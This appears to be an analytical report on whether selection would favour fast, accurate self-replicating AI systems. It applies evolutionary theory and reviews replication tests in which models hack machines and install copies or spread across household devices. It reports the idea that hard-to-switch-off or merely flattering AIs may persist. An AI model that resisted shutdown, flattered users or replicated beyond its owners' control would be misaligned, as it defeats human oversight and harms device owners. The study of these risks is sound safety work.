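# Competition among self-replicating AIs: which traits would spread

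## The argument and the terms it uses

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when some members leave more copies than others because of traits the copies inherit. Charles Darwin proposed it to explain plants and animals, but the logic does not depend on genes, and in the past few years biologists, economists and computer scientists have applied it to artificial intelligence. AI systems are software, so anyone who has the files and enough computers to run them can turn one system into a thousand. If some kinds of AI system leave many more copies than others, later populations will consist mostly of the kinds that leave the most. A natural guess is that these will be the kinds that work fastest and most accurately.

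Set out in full, the argument behind that guess has five premises:

1. AI systems make copies that inherit their traits, with variations.
2. Copies need resources (computing power, electricity, money) and information, and both are scarce.
3. Faster and more accurate variants obtain more of both.
4. People's judgement and human rules of competition make speed and accuracy decisive.
5. Nothing stops selection from running on.

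The conclusion is that fast and accurate variants spread. A variant is a version of an AI system that differs from others in a trait its copies inherit. Human rules of competition are property, contract, honest dealing and limits on force, to the extent that someone enforces them.

This five-step form is a reconstruction. Several authors have argued for parts of it, and the most similar arguments are in a 1976 chapter about molecules and a 2023 paper about AI.

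### The nearest relatives

In *The replicators*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) imagined the sea before life began as a soup of small molecules. A larger molecule formed by accident and worked as a template. Loose building blocks stuck to matching parts of it and formed a new chain, which then split off. The copying was imperfect, so in time the soup held several varieties, and Dawkins asked which of them would become common. Longevity helps, because a molecule that lasts has longer to make copies. Speed of replication, which he also calls fecundity, matters even more. In his example, one variety copies itself once a week and another once an hour, so a molecule of the second makes 168 copies in the time the first takes to make one. Accuracy of replication helps too, because a variety loses each miscopy and all its descendants. Dawkins compares a variety that errs in every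 tenth copy with one that errs in every hundredth. If each molecule makes one copy per round, the less accurate variety multiplies by 1.9 a round and the more accurate one by 1.99. From an equal start, the more accurate variety is ahead by about ten to one after fifty rounds.

Scarcity enters the story late. The replicators use up the building blocks, the varieties compete for what remains, and some of them die out.

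Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. He expects many AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) that differ in their goals, their pictures of the world and their skill at planning. He expects new agents to resemble old ones because developers customise, reuse and imitate what already works. He also expects agents that are "more accurate, efficient, adaptable" to be more likely to propagate, which is close to premise 3. But he reaches a different and darker conclusion, that selection favours selfish AIs. Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, made the part of the argument about speed, that the version that propagates fastest comes to dominate.

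The argument about AI differs from Dawkins's argument about the primordial soup in two ways. First, it leaves longevity out of the premises, although longevity has an obvious counterpart in AI. Hendrycks notes that operators are more likely to switch off an AI system that is easy to switch off, while one that is harder to switch off stays around to leave successors. Second, "accurate" has changed its meaning. Dawkins meant how closely a copy matches its original, which biologists call fidelity. People who call an AI system accurate usually mean that its beliefs or outputs match the facts. These two kinds of accuracy are independent. A computer can copy an inaccurate weather model bit for bit, so the ten-to-one advantage worked out above is not evidence that good forecasters spread.

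### When selection happens

The usual test for whether selection will occur comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritable fitness). While all three hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed that the principles require no particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits could pass through culture as well as chromosomes, and that they apply to molecules, cells or whole populations as well as to animals.

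The argument's original wording needed correcting. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that the trait must be heritable but fitness need not be. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller, even if tall and short individuals then reproduce equally. Later versions of the argument, including one by Lewontin, require variation in a trait, inheritance of that trait, and differences in number of offspring associated with the trait.

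Another of Godfrey-Smith's cases matters more for AI. Every individual of type A splits into two after one day, and every individual of type B does so after two. A multiplies by 2 a day and B by about 1.41 (the square root of 2), so after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. A definition of fitness that ignores time misses this difference, because individuals of both types leave two offspring. In this report, fitness therefore means the average number of copies a variant leaves per period. It depends directly on copying speed, the number of copies a variant makes per unit of time.

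Premises 1 and 3 roughly correspond to Lewontin's conditions. Premise 1 supplies variation and inheritance, and premise 3 supplies the difference in fitness, provided that a variant with more resources and information uses them to make more copies. Selection does not require premise 2. Lewontin writes that competition for a scarce resource is "not integral to the argument". If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the population still rises. Scarcity affects whether the slower strain's numbers also fall.

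In a later book, Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) records this definition and the disputes around it. A slightly narrower sense is more useful here: a replicator is anything that gets copied and whose own features affect how often that happens. It doesn't have to copy itself unaided. Even genes are copied only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery. So an AI system that engineers copy because it sells well is a replicator in this sense, even if it has never copied itself.

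Godfrey-Smith goes further and denies that selection needs replicators. Parents and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations, and faithful copying is one way to achieve this. That loosens premise 1 considerably. If a company trains a new model from scratch, on much the same data and with much the same design as the last one, the new model may still inherit some resemblance even though the company copied no file.

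### The Price equation

The three conditions determine the direction of change. The Price equation gives the amount by tracking the average value of any trait from one round of copying to the next. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation in a few lines.

Give each variant in the population a share x, a fitness f and a trait value z. The trait can be anything measurable, such as answers per second. Write f̄ and z̄ for the population averages of fitness and trait, and z′ for the average trait value among a variant's copies, which may differ from z because copying can go wrong. A variant with above-average fitness gains share, so after selection its share is s = x · f / f̄. The new average of the trait is then the sum of s · z′ over all variants. Subtract the old average and split the result into the part due to shifting shares and the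 part due to imperfect copying:

Δz̄ = Cov(f / f̄, z) + Σ s · (z′ − z)

The change in the average trait equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus the average change in the trait between originals and their copies. The first term is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second is negative when copies tend to have less of the trait than their originals.

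For example, a population might start with 50 fast systems with fitness 1.2 and 50 slow ones with fitness 1.0. After one round there are 60 fast systems and 50 slow ones, so the fast systems' share is 54.5%. The equation gives the same figure if z is 1 for a fast system and 0 for a slow one, which makes z̄ the share of fast systems. The covariance is 0.045 and, if copying is perfect, the second term is zero, so the share rises by 4.5 percentage points. The share is 86% after ten rounds and above 97% after twenty.

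There are still fifty slow systems after that first round. Their number drops to about 45 only if the available hardware can run no more than a hundred systems and the cut falls evenly on both kinds. The argument depends on premise 2 for this drop.

If 5% of the copies of fast systems come out slow, the second term is −0.027, and the share of fast systems rises only to 51.8%. If one in twelve comes out slow, the two terms cancel and the share does not change. A fairly modest rate of miscopying can thus offset a 20% fitness advantage.

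If the trait is fitness and copies match their originals exactly, the equation becomes Fisher's fundamental theorem. Average fitness then rises by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, so it never falls. In the example, it rises from 1.1 to about 1.109. Harris warns that this is no longer guaranteed once copying introduces appreciable changes, and an AI that redesigns its successors may change them a great deal.

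The equation takes fitness as an input, so somebody or something outside it has to determine fitness. In Harris's model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing resource that humans choose to give its descendants. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call this a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria of success and control which AIs reproduce. They contrast it with an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and no one controls copying. A sceptic, writing in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), accepts the distinction and uses it to argue that evolution does not by itself make AIs selfish or dangerous, because whether they become so depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

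Premises 4 and 5 are hard to reconcile on this point. If people's judgement decides which AIs leave copies, people can also decide to stop, so premise 5 is plausible only if there is a reason they won't, most obviously rivalry between companies or states. If no one controls copying, premise 5 is easy to believe, but people's judgement no longer gives fast, accurate AIs an advantage. Defenders of the argument can try to keep both premises by saying that people choose individually, one purchase or deployment at a time, while nobody chooses the overall result. That position is coherent, and it makes the conclusion depend on what those buyers reward.

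### Spreading, being good and wanting to spread

People who discuss AI evolution often conflate three claims: that a trait spreads, that it is good for people, and that an AI wants to spread. None of these claims implies another.

The first is a claim about fitness, which here means a count of copies. In everyday use, "the fittest" means something closer to merit or all-round superiority. Matthen and Ariew (2002) call an organism's overall competitive advantage its "vernacular fitness" and observe that it only ranks organisms. It cannot be used to predict how large an evolutionary change will be. Likewise, knowing that one AI system is better than another in some general sense does not yield the 1.2 and 1.0 that the calculation needs. When fitness is a count of copies, "the fittest variants spread" is close to a truth of arithmetic and adds nothing to what we know about AI. The claim that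 speed and accuracy raise the count, however, could turn out to be false.

Whether a trait helps its carrier multiply faster depends on the surroundings. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues, who mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and let the molecules multiply. One mutant was resistant to a chemical that slows RNA synthesis. With the chemical in the tube, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary molecule every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. The mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present, so it would be odd to call the mutant the better molecule.

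Many traits also spread because they are useful to people. Hendrycks lists usefulness among the traits likely to help an AI system propagate, followed by merely appearing useful. An AI that only appears useful can win adoption just as well, for instance by telling users what they already believe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, whose discussion of selection draws on his paper, includes the heading "Fitter technologies are selected, for good and bad". Szentes gives an economist's version of the argument, in which small errors in code produce AIs that promote their own reproduction to excess and crowd out AIs that use resources efficiently. Hendrycks also objects that many admirers of machine evolution conflate evolution with progress and goodness, citing reported remarks by Google's co-founder Larry Page and the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton. He is right to object,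 because even a correct forecast that some kind of AI will become common gives no reason to welcome it.

Dawkins says of his molecules that "nothing actually 'wants' to evolve". They struggled without feelings of any kind, only in the sense that some varieties left more copies than others. When Hendrycks calls AIs selfish, he likewise means that their behaviour propagates their information at others' expense. He compares them to the liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, drives ants up blades of grass where cattle will eat them. An AI system might have a plan, since developers build such systems partly to plan, but a large number of copies doesn't show that it does. That takes separate evidence about the system's goals. For example, a model with no aim of its own can spread because thousands of people download it, and a model that does aim to copy itself might be stuck on a machine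 with no network connection.

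## Whether AI systems copy themselves, vary and compete

Premise 1 is that AI systems make copies that inherit their traits, with variations. Whether this is true depends on what "AI system" means, because people and programs copy at least four different things that are called that.

### What a copy inherits

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A copy of a weights file matches the original bit for bit, so it inherits everything the model learned, including its mistakes.

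An agent is a model plus the software and instructions that let it use tools, keep notes and work through long tasks. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that in OpenClaw and similar frameworks for running agents, text files of about 50 KB define the agent. The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, twenty million times as much. A copy of the text files inherits the agent's instructions and notes but not its abilities, which come from whatever model the agent uses, often a commercial one running on a company's computers. Such agents are very easy to copy, but also fairly easy to stop, since the company can close the account.

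Users who share a prompt or a persona (a description of a character for the model to play) pass on only text. The same prompt can produce quite different behaviour on two models, so behaviour is inherited less faithfully.

A model's design consists of its architecture, training data and training procedure. A new model built from an old design only resembles the earlier model. Engineers copy designs, with growing help from AI. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported data from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, suggesting that AI had sped up coding, debugging and research. Anthropic said that AI that advances without human involvement may come soon, so for now copying designs still requires people.

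### Copying by people

People also do nearly all the copying of the other three kinds. A company that rents out a model starts more instances when demand rises, which multiplies the model without changing it. Variation arises when someone fine-tunes a model (trains it further on chosen examples) or forks an agent's code (takes a copy and develops it separately). The new version keeps most of its parent's traits and adds a few of its own. If other people build on it, their versions inherit the new traits.

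One such trait is a willingness to answer dangerous requests, which developers train most models to refuse. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can cheaply remove these refusals, and the developer can't patch weights that other people host. The altered version can keep leaving descendants without the original developer's approval.

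Some models and agents also attract far more users than others, so some have more copies than others. Premise 1 is therefore already true of AI systems that people copy. But the premise is about AI systems that make the copies themselves, and the evidence for that comes almost entirely from laboratories.

### Tests of copying without people

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, set out a threat model it called rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control obtain money, buy computing power, and use it to run more agents. METR reasoned through this scenario step by step, and researchers have since measured how well models perform many of the steps.

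The most systematic measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025). *RepliBench* divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running out of human control. It tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks covering these abilities, in sealed environments with simulated payment processors and cloud providers. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9. These scores count a success if any one of ten attempts works, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts would score above 50%. That standard is lenient, though perhaps fair for a program that can keep trying unnoticed. None of the models could pass the identity checks that financial services require.

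Scores have risen quickly. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute found the models strongest at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at installing copies of themselves and keeping those copies running.

RepliBench tests the parts of self-replication separately, so a failure is more informative than a success. A model that can't do one necessary part almost certainly can't do the whole, but a model that can do every part may still fail to link them. With an independent 60% chance of success at each of four steps, a model would complete all four only 13% of the time.

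A team at Fudan University tested the whole sequence and reported that two open-weight models made running copies of themselves, one in 50% of attempts and the other in 90%. Neither was among the strongest models of its day. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the work, found gaps in the statistics. The copies also ran on a separate filesystem, which is very different from running on a stranger's computer.

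Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, set a harder task in May 2026, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each model had to break into another machine on a test network and install a working copy there, which could then attack the next machine. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6 to 19%. Among closed models, whose owners keep the weights private, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%.

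But the closed models were installing Qwen's weights, not their own. A copy made by Opus inherits Opus's instructions but none of its skill. The 81% therefore applies only to the first generation, because Qwen attempts all the later copies.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, objected that the researchers had planted the weaknesses the models exploited, and compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He added that sending 100 GB across a company's network for every newly hacked machine would be very conspicuous. This second objection applies to AIs that copy their model weights, but hardly at all to a 50 KB agent that uses a model hosted by someone else.

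The models in Palisade's test were also following instructions. The UK AI Security Institute said in its trends report that there was no evidence yet of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals who use agents to automate known hacking techniques. Who starts the process makes little difference to the evolutionary argument, because once a criminal releases a self-copying program, selection can act on the copies.

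### Anthropic's study of household devices

A self-copying program needs an income to rent computers, but it can instead break into them and use its victims' hardware. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described such a prototype in his newsletter *Import AI*. Researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow built a virus that uses an AI model to break into computers and then runs the model on their graphics chips.

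Anthropic studied whether AI models could self-replicate on much weaker devices, and published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* on 12 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three relevant experiments.

In one, the researchers ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), on Android television boxes costing about $55 each. The model didn't fit in one box, so they spread it over fifteen. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

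In another test, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to set up the software needed to run an AI model on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types of device.

The test of spreading used eight emulated Android devices in a data centre. The researchers deliberately left every device open, so the models didn't have to break in. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread through all eight devices in four of five trials and through seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device.

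No model in the study copied itself onto a household device and continued from there. The models that could complete the whole process were too large for the devices, and the smaller ones couldn't complete it reliably. According to Anthropic's summary in the Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual tasks but struggle with the full process, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests. Anthropic projected that smaller models could reach the required ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

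A simulation of successive generations matters more for premise 1. Each copy passed on notes about what had worked and what had failed, and Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that Qwen3.5-9B's success at setting up new devices rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Copies with identical weights can therefore still vary in their notes, which their own copies inherit and which affect how well they spread. The improvement isn't yet selection, because it would also occur along a single line of descent with no rivals.

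Security experts disagreed about how seriously to take the study. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions was no security crisis. He called the study an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after several months of incidents with rogue agents, but warned against reading it as a prediction. She said of its likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

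Martin is right about what the experiments demonstrated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked devices) in 6 to 12 months, and the experiments showed nothing close to that. Martin's criticism is weaker against the projection, which concerns models that don't exist yet, and Ji's caution about it seems about right. When outages hit several large American organisations in November 2026, some people suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

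### The break-even condition

An AI system that can copy itself will spread only if each copy, on average, obtains enough resources to support more than one successor before someone shuts it down. If the average is below one, the population shrinks, however skilful the first copy was.

For a system that pays its way, the condition takes one line. Let a copy earn y dollars a day and cost c dollars a day to run. Let a successor cost K dollars to set up, failed attempts included, and let a copy survive T days on average. If it spends its whole surplus on successors, the average number it leaves is

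R = (y − c) · T / K

The population grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

The figures in this example are invented but not absurd. A copy rents a chip for $48 a day and earns $60 a day from online work, which leaves a surplus of $12. A successor costs $120, so the copy can pay for one every ten days. If copies last 30 days on average, each pays for an average of three successors (R = 3), and the population doubles in less than eleven days. If the copies all sell the same kind of work and their growing numbers push daily income down to $52, the surplus falls to $4, R falls to 1 and growth stops. Income has fallen by only about 13%, but that removes two thirds of the surplus. At $50 a day, R is 0.5 and the population shrinks.

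Faster detection has the same effect. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian report on the Anthropic study, states that defenders cleaned up 92% of Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices, within 14 days. If the rate of loss is constant, the average life is about five and a half days. With that lifespan and an income of $60 a day, R is only 0.55, and a copy would need to earn about $70 a day to break even.

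Stolen hardware costs nothing to rent, so a program that spreads this way is limited by time instead of money. Anthropic said that such a network could keep growing, though more slowly than some conventional malware, if the hijacked devices infected enough others. Centrum.cz reports that the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to set up the software on a new device. If each copy lasted five and a half days, it would have time for roughly 2.6 to 4.7 attempts. That would produce about 1.2 to 2.1 successors at a 45% success rate, or 2.2 to 4 at 84%. The larger model needed 71 to 150 hours, which leaves time for 0.9 to 1.9 attempts, so it could produce fewer than one successor per copy even if every attempt succeeded. These estimates are optimistic because they leave out the time needed to find a device and get in. They also assume that a small model can complete the whole sequence, which none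 did in the study.

A copy running on household devices could probably earn very little money. At 0.39 tokens a second, fifteen boxes together produce about 34,000 tokens a day. OhmyNews' *먹지도 자지도 않는 해커, 혼자 취약점 찾아 공격하는 AI*, reporting on a Google study of cybercrime, says that thieves resell stolen access to AI models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens. Even at the top price, the boxes would earn 84 cents a day. Such a system would have to live as a parasite, a replicator that spreads by using resources or copying machinery that belong to others.

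Anthropic's researchers don't claim to know which kind of self-replicating model would succeed. They told readers to consider a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they also raised the possibility of a powerful hacking model that breaks into data centres, or one that scams people for computing credits. The values of y, c, K and T would be quite different for each. A data-centre chip runs a model far faster than a television box, but its owner has more reason to notice that someone else is using it.

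### Whether the copies compete

Premise 2 is that the resources and information that copies need are scarce. Storing a copy of a model takes only disk space, but running one takes chips and electricity, which are expensive enough to be worth stealing. In some cases in the Google study, intruders used more than $100,000 of AI computing in a day at a victim's expense.

Scarcity would arrive later on household devices. Anthropic estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which infected about two million devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of an AI model, or roughly one copy for every fifteen devices. While most of those devices were still free, rival variants could all grow without competing for them. Once the devices filled up, each new copy would need devices that other copies already held. The variants might well compete for better hardware before then, because all 133,000 copies together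 would have no more computing power than about 40 high-end AI chips.

Information fits Premise 2 less well, because a thousand copies can read the same manual without using it up. Access can run short, however. A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, and a flaw in a device is no use after the manufacturer repairs it, so one careless copy that alerts the owner or manufacturer can end access for the others. Premise 2 therefore holds for copies that are running and the computing power they use, but only partly for information.

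### Where Lewontin's conditions hold today

Lewontin's three conditions (variation, inheritance and unequal numbers of copies) hold to different degrees for each kind of copy.

| Unit | Who copies it now | Variation | Inheritance | Unequal numbers of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Companies and users | Yes, mainly from fine-tuning | Exact, until someone retrains the copy | Yes, through demand |
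| Agent files | Developers and users | Yes, from edits and notes | Instructions and notes, but not abilities | Yes, through adoption |
| Prompts and personas | Users | Yes, from rewording | Text only; behaviour depends on the model | Yes, through imitation |
| Designs | Engineers, with AI help | Yes, from new data and methods | Partial resemblance | Yes, through imitation |
| Weights that an AI system installs | AI systems in tests | Some, from notes and choice of model | Exact for the installed model, which may not be the copier | In tests only |

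All three conditions hold for the copies that people make, so selection among AI systems is already possible and probably under way. Researchers have also seen each condition in some form in systems that copy themselves. Qwen3.5-9B's notes varied and were passed to later copies, and in Palisade's test one Qwen model copied itself more reliably than another. But these systems lack a lasting population. Selection needs many copies over many generations, and Anthropic's test of spreading covered only eight machines. Nobody has shown a self-copying AI system that keeps making copies faster than it loses them on real devices while the owners try to remove it.

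## When the fastest copier wins

No self-copying AI has a lasting population yet, so the case for speed rests on mathematics and on experiments with simpler replicators. Premise 3 is about AI systems that work fast, whereas selection acts on copying speed. Working faster speeds up copying if it lets a system pay for its next copy sooner. But a model that answers twice as fast as its rival can still copy more slowly if it takes four times as long to install.

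### Growth with resources to spare

While every copy can find what it needs, a population grows exponentially, which means that it doubles in a fixed time whatever its size. Suppose one variant doubles every 10 hours and a rival every 11, and the rival starts with a thousand copies for each copy of the faster variant. After t hours the faster variant has gained on the rival by a factor of

2^(t/10) / 2^(t/11) = 2^(t/110)

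The ratio of the faster variant's copies to its rival's therefore doubles every 110 hours. Ten doublings make up a thousandfold deficit, so the faster variant catches up after about 1,100 hours, or 46 days. After another 46 days, it outnumbers the rival by a thousand to one. A larger head start makes little difference, since starting the rival with ten thousand copies instead of a thousand would delay the crossover by only 15 days.

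But in 1,100 hours the faster variant doubles 110 times, which would turn one copy into about 10^33, far more than any supply of computers could run. Starting from one fast copy and a thousand slow ones, the two variants would fill the 133,000 places in Anthropic's hypothetical botnet in a little over three days, and there would still be fewer than two fast copies for every thousand slow ones.

After that, new copies can only replace ones that disappear. If defenders removed copies of both variants as quickly as they removed Mirai, and the shortage slowed both variants' copying in the same proportion, the fast variant would need roughly another year to match the other variant's numbers, but it would still eventually win. The weakest assumption is that a shortage slows both variants equally.

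### Growth on a scarce resource

Ecologists have studied this problem for decades. Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, complained that the standard equations of competition recorded how much each species harmed the others without stating a cause. He modelled what each species consumes instead. In a common version with a single resource, each copy of a variant makes new copies at the rate

aR / (K + R)

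R is the amount of the resource available, a is the variant's top copying rate, and K is the amount of resource at which it copies at half that rate. Copies disappear at a rate m. (These are the usual letters in ecology, and they have nothing to do with the R and K of the break-even condition for self-copying AIs.) The variant holds steady when copying equals loss. Setting aR / (K + R) equal to m and solving for R gives

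R* = mK / (a − m)

The variant shrinks when less than R* of the resource is available. When more is available, it grows and uses more, so a variant on its own draws the resource down to its R*. When several variants share the resource, the one with the lowest R* keeps growing after the others have stopped. It draws the resource below the level the others need to replace their losses, so they die out. *Competition*, a chapter of a university textbook, describes the winner as the species that depletes the resource most.

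Let m be 0.2 a day. A fast variant with a = 1 and K = 10 needs 2.5 units of the resource to hold steady. A slow but frugal one with a = 0.5 and K = 1 needs only 0.67. Their net growth per copy per day depends on how much is available:

| Resource available | Fast variant | Frugal variant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.71 | +0.30 |
| 8 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| 2.5 | 0 | +0.16 |
| 0.67 | −0.14 | 0 |

The fast variant grows faster at first, but the frugal one grows faster once the resource falls below 8 units. When the frugal variant has drawn the resource down to 0.67 units, the fast variant's numbers halve every five days.

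If the loss rate m rises above 0.44, the fast variant has the lower R* and wins. At 0.5 or more, the frugal one can't survive however much of the resource is available. *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* describes the same effect in general terms (more removal favours the species with the highest maximum growth rate), although this explanation did not fit the microbes in its own experiments. Defenders removed Mirai at about 0.18 a day, close to the rate in the example. If they removed self-copying AIs more than twice as fast, at a rate above 0.44, both variants would suffer but the faster one would win. The fast variant also benefits when the supply comes in bursts, such as when hackers discover a flaw that opens thousands of devices at once, because it grows faster than the frugal one whenever more than 8 units are free.

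The reversal also requires a trade-off between speed and frugality, since a variant that is better at both wins under any conditions. Microbes often face this trade-off. *Pulsed, continuous or somewhere in between* gives the usual explanation, that organisms investing energy in a high maximum growth rate become worse at taking up scarce nutrients.

For an ecological theory, this one has done well in tests. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a review in which about 75% of tests supported Tilman's predictions. Of 25 studies of phytoplankton (drifting algae and other microbes), 23 strongly supported them.

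### Scarce computing power

In computing, R could stand for idle machines, either unrented chips or insecure devices that no program has hijacked. The loss rate m would cover crashes, closed accounts and clean-ups. K would be high for a variant that copies well only when many machines are free at once. The 26-billion-parameter model that Anthropic spread over fifteen television boxes would presumably have a higher K than a model small enough to run on one box.

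R could also be customers. A theoretical biologist who writes on Substack as alexwasburne treats buyers as the resource for which AI tools compete, and expects small, specialised models to win because they do niche tasks with less computing power. The rule gives more support for small models winning than for specialised ones winning, because models that serve different customers depend on different resources, and Tilman's theory then allows several of them to coexist.

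The model fits AI badly in other ways. Tilman assumed that species affect each other only by using resources, whereas one AI system could delete another, lock it out of a device or help it. He also assumed that competitors don't control the supply rate of the resource, but an AI that earns money might pay for new computers. The second problem may be less serious than it looks, because *How public can public goods be* shows that the R* rule still holds in a model where some competitors produce the resource themselves.

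Price is a bigger problem, because an AI agent with money can outbid a rival for a chip, while algae can't bid for phosphate. The surviving variant is then the one that can pay the highest rent and still replace itself. Suppose copies of two variants, A and B, last 30 days on average. A copy of A earns $58 a day and a successor costs $30. A copy of B earns $60 a day and a successor costs $60. At a rent of $48 a day, A can pay for a successor every three days and B every five, so A spreads faster.

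As the copies multiply, they bid up the rent. At $57, A has a surplus of $1 a day, which pays for exactly one successor in 30 days. B has $3 a day, enough for one and a half, so it keeps growing until the rent reaches $58, which leaves A with no surplus. As in Tilman's model, the faster copier loses once the resource is short, but here the winner is the variant that earns the most from a chip, which may not be the one that can get by on the least. This is probably the best support for premise 3, since fast and accurate work is one way to earn more from a chip, but it applies only where AIs have to pay for their hardware.

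### Faster and slower than exponential

Exponential growth requires that each copy multiplies at the same rate however many others of its kind there are. The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith covered the other cases too, with an equation that *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* restates:

dx/dt = k · x^q

A variant with x copies grows at a rate of k · x^q, where k is a constant that differs between variants and q sets how strongly growth depends on the number of copies. The growth per copy is therefore k · x^(q − 1), and the outcome of competition depends on how that changes as x rises.

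If q is below 1, a variant's growth per copy falls as it becomes common, so rare variants catch up and all of them coexist. If q = ½ and all variants are removed at the same rate, each settles at a number proportional to k². A variant with twice the k of another ends up four times as common but doesn't eliminate it.

If q is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the variant with the highest k displaces the rest.

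If q is above 1, growth per copy rises with the number of copies, so the first variant to grow large wins. With q = 2, growth per copy is k · x. A newcomer with twice the k of an established rival still loses if it starts with a third as many copies, because its growth per copy is proportional to 2 × 1 = 2, while the rival's is proportional to 1 × 3 = 3.

When q is below 1, the equation implies that no variant can ever die out, because growth per copy goes to infinity as x approaches zero. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an artefact. It models the chemistry that slows these replicators down, in which single strands pair up with others of their own kind and can't be copied while paired. In this model, a rare variant grows at a finite maximum rate, and it dies out if the system removes copies faster than that.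 Raising the supply of the resource reduced the number of variants that could coexist.

Kovács and colleagues also added a replicator that grows exponentially because its strands don't pair up in this way. If the system can hold more strands in total, the exponential replicator takes all the extra room. It can become by far the most common even if it copies more slowly than the others, because their copies get in one another's way.

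In the simulations in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, the vast majority of variants coexisted despite random fluctuations when populations were large and differences in copying rate were small.

AI populations could plausibly follow any of these laws. Copies that each rent a chip and work alone would grow exponentially while chips are cheap. Copies that all depend on the same security flaw, or all sell the same service, limit one another's growth, which pushes q below 1 and leaves room for variants that use another flaw or sell something else. Copies that share what they learn could push q above 1, because each new copy makes the others more effective. A popular open-weight model gets a similar boost when its users write tools for it. When q is above 1, speed matters mainly at the start, and a faster newcomer might never catch up.

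Whether slower copiers survive depends on how replicators are removed as well as how fast they copy. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* reports Szathmáry and Lifson's result that, among replicators that share building blocks, the weakest die out only if the rate of copying depends on population size at least as strongly as the rate of destruction does. Even exponential copiers can coexist if each variant's risk of removal rises with its own numbers, because any variant that pulls ahead is then more likely to be removed. Self-replicating AIs may well face this kind of removal, since security teams may concentrate on the largest botnet.

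### What Spiegelman's molecules lost

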